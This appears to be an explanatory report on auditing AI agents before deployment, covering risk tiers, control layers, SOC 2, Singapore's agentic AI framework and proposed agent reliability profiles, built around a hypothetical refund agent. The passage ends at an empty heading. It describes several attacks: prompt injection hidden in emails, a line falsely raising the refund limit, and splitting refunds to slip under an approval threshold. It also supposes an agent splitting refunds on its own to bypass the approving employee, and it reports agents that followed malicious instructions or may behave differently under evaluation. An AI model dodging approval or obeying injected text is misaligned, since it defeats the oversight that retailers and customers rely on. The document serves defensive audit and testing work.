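# Risk-Tiered Deployment Audits for AI Agents: What They Require and Whether the Controls Are Tested

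## What a pre-deployment audit of an AI agent checks

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to plan and take actions through software tools with limited human input between steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process applications. Before an organisation lets an agent act on its real systems, it may hold a pre-deployment audit, in which its own staff or an outside firm review the controls around the agent and decide whether it can go live. A control is any measure meant to prevent, limit, detect or reverse harm by the agent, such as a spending limit or a rule that an employee must approve certain actions.

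Reviewers can sign off on a complete list of controls even if nobody has tried to bypass them. Anyone who relies on that approval therefore needs to know what the organisation had to show before release and whether anyone tried to bypass the controls.

### From answers to actions

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. If it invents a refund policy, no money moves until someone acts on it. An agent can send the email, change the record or make the payment itself, with no person involved in most steps. To do so, it holds credentials (passwords or access keys) for other systems, and anyone who manages to steer the agent can use the access they provide. One simple way to steer it is prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's input, often in a document or web page, that makes it follow an outsider's instructions.

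The number of steps an agent takes between human checks matters as much as what any single step can do. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent's run as a trajectory, the recorded sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and their results. When an agent works on a reported fault in a software project, the trajectory often exceeds 40 steps. A wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have been based on it. A conventional program tends to stop with an error where it breaks, whereas an agent can carry on and finish with a wrong or unsafe result. The same input can also lead to different runs, so a test that passes today may fail tomorrow with no change to the agent.

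### A refund agent and its layers

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent for customer service. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to 500 euros on its own. The retailer puts controls around it at several places, or layers:

| Layer | Controls on the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | Standing instructions restrict refunds to cases that fit the retailer's policy; a filter screens incoming emails for prompt injection |
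| Tools | The refund tool rejects any single payment above 500 euros; the order tool can read records but cannot change them |
| Running environment | The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which can reach only the mailbox, the order database and the payment service |
| Human approval | An employee decides on every refund above 500 euros |
| Monitoring | A log stores each step; an alert goes out when the day's refunds pass 10,000 euros; a stop button cancels the agent's payment key |

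The security company Adversa AI, in its *AIRQ Introduction*, instead sorts controls by the stage at which they act, from input filters to monitoring of what happened.

Several layers help only if they do not all fail for the same reason. The standing instructions work only while the model follows them, and a well-written email may be enough to make it stop. The refund tool's limit is enforced by ordinary code, which rejects a 501-euro refund regardless of the model's reasoning. The limit and the sandbox are forms of containment, meaning controls that restrict what an agent can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. An auditor who finds "refund limit: 500 euros" in a document should therefore check whether code enforces the limit or whether it appears only in the model's instructions, which the model may not follow.

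### Risk tiers

An organisation with two hundred agents cannot examine all of them as closely as the one that moves money, so it assigns each agent a risk tier before release. The tier determines how many controls the agent needs and how much evidence must support them. The team might just fill in a form for an agent that only drafts replies for an employee to send. If an agent can change suppliers' bank details, the organisation might require an outside firm to attack it before anyone switches it on.

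Methods for calculating an agent's risk tier differ, but the usual inputs are autonomy (how much the agent does before a person reviews its work), data access, reversibility (whether the organisation can undo its actions) and blast radius. Blast radius means the systems, data and money the agent could affect if it failed or if someone took it over.

The refund agent acts alone on most cases and reads names, addresses and order histories. Money it pays to a customer in error is hard to get back. The limit applies to each refund and does not cap the total, so the agent's blast radius depends on how many refunds it grants. If a fault led it to grant the full 500 euros to each of 1,000 customers in a day, the retailer would lose 500,000 euros. The alert at 10,000 euros reduces that loss only if somebody reads it and presses the stop button in time.

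General scoring schemes can miss this. Adversa AI rates blast radius on six factors: code execution, file access, network access, credentials, authority to act without approval, and the power to change live infrastructure. It doesn't rate reversibility or the amount of money at stake separately, though these two make up most of the refund agent's risk. A tier can also go out of date. If the retailer raises the limit to 5,000 euros, the agent and its list of controls look the same on paper, but each mistake can cost ten times as much.

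### Design and operation

Auditors have long distinguished between a control's design effectiveness and its operational effectiveness. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies standard audit practice, including this distinction, to AI developers. A control is effective in design if it would deal with the risk when working as described, and effective in operation if it does work in practice. For the refund limit, a reviewer of the design would ask whether 500 euros is sensible, whether the check covers every route by which the agent can pay, and who may change the number. A reviewer of its operation would go through a year of refunds and look for any above 500 euros that no employee approved.

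The best-known illustration is SOC 2, an examination that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) defines for companies that provide services to others, such as cloud software firms. A retailer that buys its refund agent from a vendor might well ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report. Under AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a Type II report contains the auditor's opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period, with a detailed description of the auditor's tests and their results. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at a given date and contains neither an opinion on their operation nor a detailed description of tests and results.

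Both judge the company partly by standards it set itself. According to AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the auditor uses the criteria to judge whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its service commitments and system requirements. If a vendor never made a commitment about manipulated refunds, the auditor has little reason to look for them.

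In a Type II examination, auditors typically test controls by checking records. In an example published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the auditor samples employees who left during the period and confirms through the ticketing system that the company revoked their access and documented it. The auditor does not try to log in with a former employee's password. For the refund agent, an auditor using the same method would sample refunds above 500 euros and look for the approval behind each. If a customer had talked the agent into three refunds of 450 euros for one sofa, the sample would include none of them because each was below the threshold.

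A new agent also has no operating period before release for a Type II opinion to cover, except perhaps a pilot. The vendor's existing report may be sound but concern systems that were running before the agent existed.

### Why SOC 2 does not require an attack

A company can satisfy AICPA's criterion CC4.1 with evaluations that involve no attack. The criterion requires a company to carry out evaluations that establish whether its internal controls are present and functioning. Like AICPA's other criteria, it comes with "points of focus", which describe its important characteristics and help people apply it. One of these includes penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system, as one kind of evaluation alongside independent certification and internal audit. But AICPA states that using the criteria does not require assessing whether a company addresses each point of focus.

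AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) stressed that the 2017 criteria had not changed and that points of focus are not themselves criteria. The compliance-software company Secureframe describes draft criteria that would apply to examinations beginning on or after 31 December 2027 if AICPA finalises them.

SOC 2 audits are stricter in practice than the text requires. Moss Adams' *Do I Need a Penetration Test for SOC Compliance?* (2026), an audit firm's guide, confirms that SOC 2 does not explicitly require a penetration test and that lacking one does not automatically prevent a report. However, the auditor may record a gap or ask for other evidence that the company finds and fixes its weaknesses. Moss Adams also reports that several Type II examinations were delayed because companies could not prove they had run a meaningful test within the period. Some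 companies had run tests too narrow to meaningfully evaluate attacks from outside.

So a SOC 2 report may rest partly on a test attack, which the reader can confirm only from the description of the tests. Even then, the attack may not have involved the agent. Moss Adams lists tests of networks, web applications, the interfaces between programs, and what an insider could reach, but not tests using an email written to mislead a language model. Adversa AI also notes that SOC 2 Type II does not assess defences specific to AI.

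Checking records is still useful. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but whose staff did not patch known vulnerabilities that attackers then exploited. A check of the patching records could have exposed that lapse without a simulated attack. Testing can't replace these checks, because a failed attempt to get past the refund limit in January doesn't show whether an engineer switched the limit off in March.

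### Three grades of evidence

Because a sign-off can rest on such different things, it helps to grade the evidence behind each control separately.

A control is graded as recorded if the only evidence for it is a document or statement saying that it exists. The refund limit gets this grade if the auditor's only evidence is a sentence in the vendor's security document that says "refunds above 500 euros require approval". The sentence may still be true, and the limit may work very well.

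A functionally tested control is one that someone has shown to work under expected conditions. For example, a tester submits a justified claim for 501 euros in a test copy of the system, and the tool blocks the payment and sends the case to an employee. The pre-deployment checklist of Huo and colleagues mostly covers this level of testing. It has five items: a system for capturing trajectories, a study of likely failures, acceptance criteria, an end-to-end test in a staging environment that mirrors the real one, and procedures for human oversight and rollback. These requirements are sensible, and many agents would probably fail them. But the end-to-end test uses realistic workflows, and none of the five items explicitly requires testing against an attacker. Elsewhere, Huo and colleagues acknowledge that security tests need hostile inputs, which are difficult to construct systematically. They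 cite evidence from open-source agent projects that only about 7 to 8 percent of tests address non-functional requirements, which include security, performance and privacy.

A control has been adversarially tested if someone competent has tried to defeat it and recorded the result. For the refund limit, the retailer might give a tester a week and an ordinary customer's email account. The tester hides a line in an email saying that the limit is now 5,000 euros, files a claim in another currency, and then requests three refunds of 450 euros on a sofa that cost 1,350. Suppose the tool rejects every payment above 500 euros but allows the three smaller ones. The limit has worked as designed, but the retailer has still paid out 1,350 euros without approval. The functional test could not have revealed this because it only tried a refund of 501 euros. Someone reading the design closely might have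 noticed the problem, but audits should not depend on that.

The number of attempts also matters, at least for controls that rely on the model's behaviour. If an email has a 1 percent chance of tricking the agent on each independent attempt, ten attempts would miss the weakness about 90 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 10 is roughly 0.90). A tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and an attacker can easily send that many emails. A report that "testers could not bypass the control" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of attempts, the testers' skill and the access they had.

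The grades describe the evidence for a control, not its strength, and auditors need to distinguish controls that are absent, controls with no published test, and controls that have failed a test. The refund agent has an alert but no hard daily cap on payments, so that control is absent. If the vendor announced a cap but published no test of it, the control would exist, but outsiders would not know how strong it was. If a tester got past the cap, the control would have failed, but the vendor would at least know what to repair.

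### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

According to Gomez and colleagues, AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also list ISO certifications and SOC 2 on public trust pages. ISO/IEC 42001, the ISO standard for AI published in 2023, covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to govern its work with AI. Adversa AI describes the standard as process-oriented and not technically prescriptive. A certificate confirms that the organisation has processes to manage AI risk, but it does not measure the controls on a particular agent.

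The retailer could hold such a certificate, with a procedure for approving new agents and a named manager responsible for each, and still release an agent that refunds the same sofa in three instalments. Gomez and colleagues find that governance audits in general cannot establish on their own whether filters or monitoring work. These audits cost little, and their findings stay valid for a long time because lines of authority change slowly. Tests of the model's behaviour give more direct evidence, but that evidence goes out of date fastest because models and attack techniques keep changing. AIUC-1, a certificate specific to agents, therefore requires repeated attack tests.

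## Singapore's governance framework for AI agents

Singapore has published guidance specifically for organisations that run AI agents, whereas SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 apply to companies whether or not they do. According to the digital ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the minister Josephine Teo launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The current text is version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June.

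The framework is one of Singapore's non-binding guidelines, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether built or bought. Its advice covers four "dimensions": assessing and limiting an agent's risks at the planning stage, making people accountable for the agent, putting technical controls in place and testing them, and giving users what they need to use the agent responsibly.

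### Risk factors, but no fixed tiers

IMDA says risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, and lists factors that affect each. The right-hand column shows how these factors apply to the online retailer's refund agent.

| Factor | Affects | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and tolerance of error | Impact | Pays out money, so mistakes cost the retailer directly |
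| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Reads names, addresses and order histories |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | Uses a payment service and reads emails from anyone |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can make payments, but can only read orders |
| Reversibility | Impact | Money paid in error is hard to get back |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Decides alone on refunds up to 500 euros |
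| Task complexity | Likelihood | Must judge whether a claim fits the policy |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | Higher if a vendor runs the agent and reveals little about it |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Low, since there is only one agent |

These factors don't sort agents into tiers, because IMDA gives them no weights, scores or thresholds. It also calls the list non-exhaustive. Two reviewers could agree on every factor for the refund agent, yet one might approve it while the other required an outside test. The list includes reversibility, which Adversa AI's blast-radius score omits, but it doesn't specify how much evidence an irreversible action needs. Once the organisation has set limits on the agent, it decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

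Companies that want tiers have to build their own. In one of the framework's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those in the middle get an AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels go to the company's enterprise architects, with testing "where appropriate". MSD was still building the software to enforce its policies while agents run, and planned to have it in place before enabling the higher levels of autonomy.

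IMDA prefers to limit agents with rules enforced in code, such as blocking access to a tool, over instructions in a prompt. Each agent should also have its own identity, so that logs record which agent acted. Employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Version 1.5 also deals with risk assessments that go out of date. IMDA advises organisations to define in advance which changes trigger a new review. Rewording a prompt may need only a light check, while a new model or a change in autonomy may call for a full one. If the retailer raised the refund limit from 500 to 5,000 euros, a sensible set of triggers would require a new review.

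### Checking whether human approval works

Many of the controls on agents require a person to approve an action. IMDA recommends requiring this approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments, and unusual behaviour. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while. An employee who has approved 400 correct refunds in a row may not check the next one closely.

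To make approval requests easier to judge, IMDA suggests keeping them short and stating the risk. It also suggests that reviewers justify high-risk decisions in writing. If the approval system fails or no reviewer is reachable, the action should be denied by default.

Version 1.5 adds ways to measure whether reviewers are paying attention. One is the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes; a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Another is response time, since very quick decisions may point to automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. It sets no threshold for any of these measures.

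An organisation can collect these figures from its ordinary logs with little extra work, and a reviewer who approves 900-euro refunds in three seconds has probably not opened the order history. But the override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were wrong. Suppose the refund agent sends 1,000 requests for approval and 20 of them are unjustified. An employee who rejects exactly those 20 has the same 2 percent override rate as one who rejects 20 requests at random and, on average, stops less than one of the unjustified refunds (2 percent of 20 is 0.4).

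The retailer could tell the two apart by adding deliberately bad requests to the queue and counting how many each employee catches. IMDA doesn't name this test among its measures, although it does recommend regular audits of whether oversight is effective. Without a similar test, the retailer knows how its employees behave when reviewing requests, but not whether they would stop a bad payment.

Asking for fewer approvals can help too. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without asking but needs the user's approval for edits and network requests. It can also ask again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed that kind of command. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lets developers run coding agents in sandboxes where some commands need no approval. Safety then depends less on the reviewer and more on the sandbox, so the sandbox needs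 testing as well.

The framework's fourth dimension, end-user responsibility, is also relevant to approval. Customers should be told that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and which person to contact if it goes wrong. For employees who work with agents, IMDA recommends training in common failures and enough practice to keep their own skills. An employee who hasn't decided a refund without the agent for a year may struggle to spot a bad decision, or to take over when the agent is down.

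### What to test before release

IMDA suggests that organisations consider four kinds of test specific to agents:

- Task execution: does the agent complete the whole task accurately? The refund agent should find the right order and pay the right amount.
- Policy compliance: does it follow the set procedure and ask for approval when it must? A 501-euro claim should reach an employee.
- Tool calls: does it use the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order? It should look up the order before it pays.
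- Robustness: how does it respond to errors and unusual cases? If the order database is down, it shouldn't guess.

The tests should cover the agent's steps as well as its final output, because an agent can issue the right refund after reading records it had no reason to open. IMDA recommends a test environment as close to the real one as is safe, and repeated runs on varied data, including small changes to the same input, to catch rare behaviour. Testers should examine each agent in a multi-agent system alone and then all of them together. Long runs produce more text than people can read, so organisations may use ordinary code to check tool calls and a second language model to judge the reasoning, with some human review.

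This is more detailed than the five-item checklist of Huo and colleagues, but neither has a pass mark. "Repeatedly" could mean five thousand runs or five, and five runs would usually miss a weakness that appears in 1 percent of runs.

None of the four tests requires an attacker, but the framework covers attacks elsewhere. IMDA suggests that a security team regularly conduct red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. For OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that works as a personal assistant through chat apps, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions hold. This is a functional test unless the tester tries to disguise the request, which makes it adversarial.

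| Kind of evidence | What IMDA recommends |
|---|---|
| Documents | A risk assessment; named responsibilities; a central register of agents and their permissions; records of delegated authority; information for users |
| Functional tests | Task execution, policy compliance, tool calls and robustness, run repeatedly; attempts at forbidden actions |
| Attacks | Regular red teaming; tests of how one compromised agent affects the others |

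An organisation could do everything in the first two rows without learning whether a customer can manipulate the agent into issuing a refund by sending it an email. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that IMDA is developing separate guidelines for testing agents, which may provide more detail.

### What companies say they did

The case studies in version 1.5 give an idea of how organisations apply this advice. Dayos, a business-automation company based in Singapore, replaced its own system for IT requests with an agent. It first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

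- Tier 1, about 60 percent of requests, includes password resets and access requests. The agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it, with no engineer involved. A reviewer audits a selection of these cases biweekly.
- Tier 2, about 30 percent, includes failed connections between systems. The agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the fix.
- Tier 3, the remaining 10 percent, includes security changes and the release of new software to live systems. The agent does not touch these.

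Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and saves 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees. The case study contains no error rate, audit findings or test attacks on the agent. These omissions matter most in tier 1, which Dayos considers safe because every action is reversible. If an attacker poses as an employee and gets a password reset, the company can reset the password again, but it can't take back files the attacker has already copied. The attacker would also be the person who confirms the agent's proposal. Dayos may well have checks against this, such as proof of identity, but the published account doesn't describe them.

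The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an internal agent at City Developments Limited (CDL), a property company, would reveal business data to employees not authorised to see it. The test used seven user accounts across four business domains. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and moved step by step towards forbidden topics, for example by asking about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue from an account limited to property data. They compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. Other companies could copy this method of adversarially testing a specific control. However, IMDA leaves the results to a separate write-up, so readers of the framework cannot tell whether the agent revealed restricted data.

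Google and three Singaporean agencies reported results from tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. In one trial the agent helped citizens apply for social assistance, and in "a significant number of cases" it included personal details that the application didn't need. In another, the agent tested chatbots for safety, and the testers' threat scenario used a malicious chatbot whose answers contained harmful instructions. In some instances the agent followed instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. The case study suggests a list of permitted websites or better prompts as remedies. Its results are more informative than a statement that the agent has safeguards, but it doesn't report the number of attempts or a repeat test with the remedies in place.

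Terminal 3 is at the other end. This data-privacy company uses an agent to run its payroll. Special hardware keeps salaries and bank details away from the agent and blocks payments outside limits that the human resources director sets each month. According to the case study, this eliminates the risk of the agent leaking that data. The design is strong in principle, because an agent can't reveal data it never receives. But the case study mentions no attempt to get past the hardware or to trick the agent into making a wrong payment within the limits, so an outside reader can treat these controls only as recorded, not tested.

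### From capabilities to controls

IMDA refers readers who want a fuller list of controls to the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which Singapore's GovTech developed. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) explains how the framework works. It starts from capabilities, meaning the actions an agent can carry out on its own, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments.

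Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyze capabilities rather than tools because tools are too numerous and change too quickly for each to have its own rules. Several products let an agent search the web, and the risks are much the same whichever one it uses. Conversely, a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and submit its own code.

The organisation then builds a risk register. Each entry must name where the risk comes from (a component such as the model, the design of the system, or a capability), how the failure happens and what harm results. A failure happens when the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. For the refund agent, one entry could be "a customer's email tricks the agent into paying an unjustified refund". The source would be the agent's capability for business transactions, the failure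 would be manipulation by a customer, and the harm would be fraud.

Each risk comes with recommended controls that reduce its likelihood or impact. A filter for prompt injection would make the fraudulent refund less likely, and the 500-euro limit would reduce the loss. Organisations must adopt Level 0 controls as they stand and should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, while Level 2 controls are recommended for high-risk systems. Because the controls are tied to risks, an auditor can trace something the agent can do to a specific control, which is harder with IMDA's general list of factors.

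The link depends on the quality of the register. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support, which keeps the list manageable but may leave out an attack until someone has published it. They also say the register needs continual updating. The capability categories are broad. An agent that can refund 50 euros and one that can refund 50,000 both have the capability for business transactions, so the organisation has to use its own knowledge to account for the difference. A control's level indicates how strongly the framework recommends it, not whether anyone has shown that it works.

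The Responsible AI team at GovTech Singapore maintains the framework. The framework's public site, *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, includes an implementation plan with worked examples.

### Six cyber agencies and a narrower permission

Joint guidance from six national cyber agencies is more restrictive about what agents should do. The Australian Signals Directorate issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with two agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ's page for it, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), gives the publication date as 1 May.

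The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The refund agent would have trouble meeting that standard because it handles personal data and pays out money, and Terminal 3's payroll agent would have even more trouble. IMDA's framework allows both companies to go ahead if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The agencies' advice is not entirely consistent, because they also give detailed guidance on agents that take high-impact actions, including a requirement that a human approve those actions beforehand.

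The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also put more weight on attacks. They recommend red teaming during development and penetration tests of agents' behaviour once the agents are running. They also say organisations should regularly assess whether an agent can bypass its own safeguards, including input filters, monitors and human approval, and use the results to validate or strengthen those controls.

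IMDA's override rates and response times help show whether a reviewer is paying attention, but an agent could also avoid the reviewer altogether, even if no customer has manipulated it. For example, the retailer's refund agent might pay 900 euros as two refunds of 450 because that closes the case faster, so the employee who approves larger refunds never sees the case. The retailer would find this only by checking whether the agent bypasses the approval step.

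The agencies acknowledge that such tests can prove little today. Results may change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. An agent may also behave differently when it is being evaluated. The agencies consider reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible" because of these gaps, and they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. Testing is still useful because a failed test reveals a weakness that the organisation can fix.

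In further guidance on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended regular red teaming and adversarial testing. But the joint guidance, like Singapore's, is advisory. The agencies set no pass mark, do not say how often to test, and disclaim responsibility for any loss from relying on the guidance.

### The case for voluntary guidance, and who checks it

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that it can change quickly. IMDA published version 1.5 four months after the launch, with feedback from more than 60 companies. It added risk factors for outside suppliers and complex systems, the measures of human oversight, and advice on reviewing changes. A legislature would struggle to match that pace, and a legal test written for one generation of agents might be useless for the next. Flexible advice also suits organisations whose agents have little in common, since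 it would make no sense to require the same tests for an agent that summarises meetings and one that pays salaries.

Companies may also share more when they face no penalty. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* reports that Amazon Web Services, Google, the bank DBS and Salesforce have contributed feedback and deployments. The weaknesses that Google and the Singaporean agencies found might never have become public if each had counted as a violation.

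The framework has no inspection, certificate or duty to report, so nobody checks whether organisations follow its advice. IMDA invites organisations to submit their own case studies, which lets companies choose which agents to present and which results to leave out. Much of the advice also begins with "consider", so a company that discussed red teaming once and decided against it could plausibly say it had followed the framework.

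LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a vendor's version of the framework, turns its advice into a checklist of 18 risks and 94 controls. The checklist makes omissions easier to spot, but a company could mark all 94 controls as met using documents alone. A legal duty to follow the framework would have the same weakness unless it also required test results.

For now, customers are the most likely to check whether an agent's controls have been tested. IMDA advises organisations that buy agents to settle security arrangements and performance guarantees in the contract, and to evaluate the vendor's security features themselves. The online retailer could refuse to buy a refund agent until the vendor shows how testers attacked the refund limit, how many times they tried and what happened. A large bank can probably insist on this evidence, but a small shop may have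 to take the vendor's word.

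## Agent profiles that join risk tiers, layers of controls and graded evidence

A shop that asks vendors to prove the limits on their refund agents may get a policy from one, a list of settings from another and a test report from a third, with no common format for comparing them. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for banks in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. They circulated the paper for comment in September as a working draft linked to MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Mike Hsu, the first author, is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

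Each profile covers one deployment, which is a particular version of the model with its tools, credentials, running environment and accountable owner. If a bank runs the same product twice, once with read-only access in a test environment and once with live credentials, it needs two profiles. In each, the bank claims only that the agent works reliably within the stated level of autonomy, setting, actions and controls. A tester can disprove a claim this specific, for example by finding that a control named in the profile is missing from the running system.

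### Autonomy, setting and actions

Hsu and colleagues describe an agent on four axes. The first is autonomy, which has five tiers:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the work | Nobody needs to, since a person is already in charge |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each started by a person | That person |
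| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person who approves |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within its limits and asks for help when uncertain or at set triggers | A person, after a handover |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system itself, by moving to a tested safe state |

An agent whose limits or fallback nobody has specified gets the status U, for unprofiled. The bank must then fix the gap, suspend the agent or document that it accepts a high risk.

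To claim T2, the bank needs an approval log showing that reviewers take their time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. Having an approval step in the software isn't enough. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent belongs in T3 whatever its settings. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting harmless but wrong proposals in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The human oversight measures in Singapore's framework lack this test. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out which scores should move an agent between tiers, and that staff would need protection from employers who use the results to punish them.

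An agent in a higher tier isn't always more dangerous. A T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that depends on a person who has stopped paying attention.

The second axis is the operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving, where the safe level of automation depends on the road and the weather. For a bank's agent, the domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases, from mortgage applications to insurance claims. An agent should recognise when a request falls outside its domain, then stop or pass the request on.

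The third axis sorts actions into twelve classes, ordered by how hard they are to undo and how far their effects can spread. Reading data is A1, writing internal records is A5, contacting customers is A7, moving money is A9 and creating other agents is A12. Each profile lists what the agent may and may not do. Judged by actions alone, an agent that works entirely by itself but can only read data is a lower risk than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. Access to very sensitive data can change that ranking, so the profile also records what data the agent can see.

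### Fifty-five controls in six layers

The fourth axis is the control envelope, the set of controls around the agent. Hsu and colleagues list 55 of them:

| Layer | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | Review of the agent's plan before it acts; refusal of prohibited requests |
| Tools | 10 | Credentials with the fewest permissions needed; caps on the value, volume and speed of transactions |
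| Harness (the software that runs the agent) | 11 | Human approval; a log of every tool call; a tested kill switch |
| Environment | 9 | A sandbox; limits on outgoing network traffic; rollback of changes |
| Between agents | 8 | Checks on messages; limits on delegation |
| Control plane (the management software of a platform for building agents) | 8 | Registration of agents and tools; evaluation before publication; staged release |

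The last two layers apply only to systems with several agents and to agents built on a shared platform, so a simple agent like the retailer's would use at most 39 controls. One of these, a cap on transaction volume, could stop the split refunds that the retailer's current limit lets through.

The catalogue doesn't prescribe a minimum set of controls for each tier. Hsu and colleagues leave that choice to the bank and its regulators, and use the profile to establish whether the chosen controls are real. Two T4 agents could both have valid profiles, one with thirty controls and the other with five. The profiles would show the difference, but a reader would still have to decide whether five controls are enough. GovTech Singapore's framework is stricter because it makes some controls compulsory.

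### What each level of evidence requires

At Level 1, which Hsu and colleagues call "asserted", the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent, and a named owner signs it. Documentation alone can be enough evidence for a control at this level, but not at any higher level. Comparing the documents with the settings can still expose problems. For example, if the policy gives an agent read-only access but its credential also allows changes, the profile must record the conflict. Level 1 should take little enough work for a bank to cover every agent it has.

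For Level 2, "validated", the bank tests the deployed agent in its own environment. The tests include ordinary tasks, requests outside the agent's domain, attempts to induce prohibited actions, hidden instructions in outside documents, broken tools and slow handovers to staff. The bank repeats the runs and sets "floors", conditions the agent must meet however well it does elsewhere. An agent that handles 99 percent of cases correctly can still fail for attempting one forbidden payment.

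Level 3, "verified", requires a qualified independent assessor to run the tests and sign the report. A bank can also have its agent tested in a shared environment with hidden scenarios, so that its results can be compared with other banks'. Hsu and colleagues record these results separately because they may not carry over to the bank's own systems.

Each axis gets its own level, and the lowest of the four becomes the profile's headline level. If an outside assessor has verified which actions the agent can take, but the only evidence for its controls is documents, the headline level is 1. This rule prevents a bank from advertising its best result as if it covered the whole agent.

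This report classes a Level 1 control as "recorded". Levels 2 and 3 can both include functional and adversarial tests, and moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes who does the testing, not how intensive it is. Hsu and colleagues list the necessary number of test repetitions as an open research question, so a reader concerned about attacks has to check the test plan as well as the level. Their test scenarios include hostile inputs, but they leave the adequacy of an agent's cybersecurity to other frameworks, so Level 3 does not guarantee protection against a determined hacker.

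### When a profile lapses, and whether anyone has used one

Each profile has an end date and a list of changes that void it earlier. Hsu and colleagues work through two examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime. Both profiles expire after one month, or sooner if there is a material change, such as to the model, tools or controls. A new kind of high-consequence action or the removal of a critical control would also ordinarily void a profile. The claim no longer holds if the agent acts outside its stated limits.

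In another example, a bank uses an agent to sort out payments that failed or need correction. The agent is in tier T2 and has a Level 2 profile. It may read, analyse, draft and write internal records, but it may not move money. When the vendor ships a new version of the model, the bank suspends the profile until it repeats the tests, whereas a SOC 2 Type II report describes a period that has already ended.

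Frequent renewal takes a lot of work. A bank with 200 agents at Level 2 would need 2,400 rounds of testing a year if every profile lasted a month. The problem is larger at banks whose staff build their own agents. BNY reports that 20,000 employees do so on its internal platform. For such cases, Hsu and colleagues propose a profile for the platform itself, whose limits apply to every agent built on it. This reduces the work considerably, but a single breach of the platform's limits would void the profiles of all those agents.

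The scheme has no published results from real agents. Its examples are illustrations, and Hsu and colleagues plan to compile profiles of actual deployments in the second of five phases. In the first phase, they want to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. Later phases include Level 2 tests and rules on who counts as an independent assessor. The plan has sensible criteria for failure. Level 1 profiles should be abandoned if they cost too much or don't help anyone decide, and Level 2 tests should turn up surprises, such as controls that a bank documented but never configured.

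### Calculating a tier

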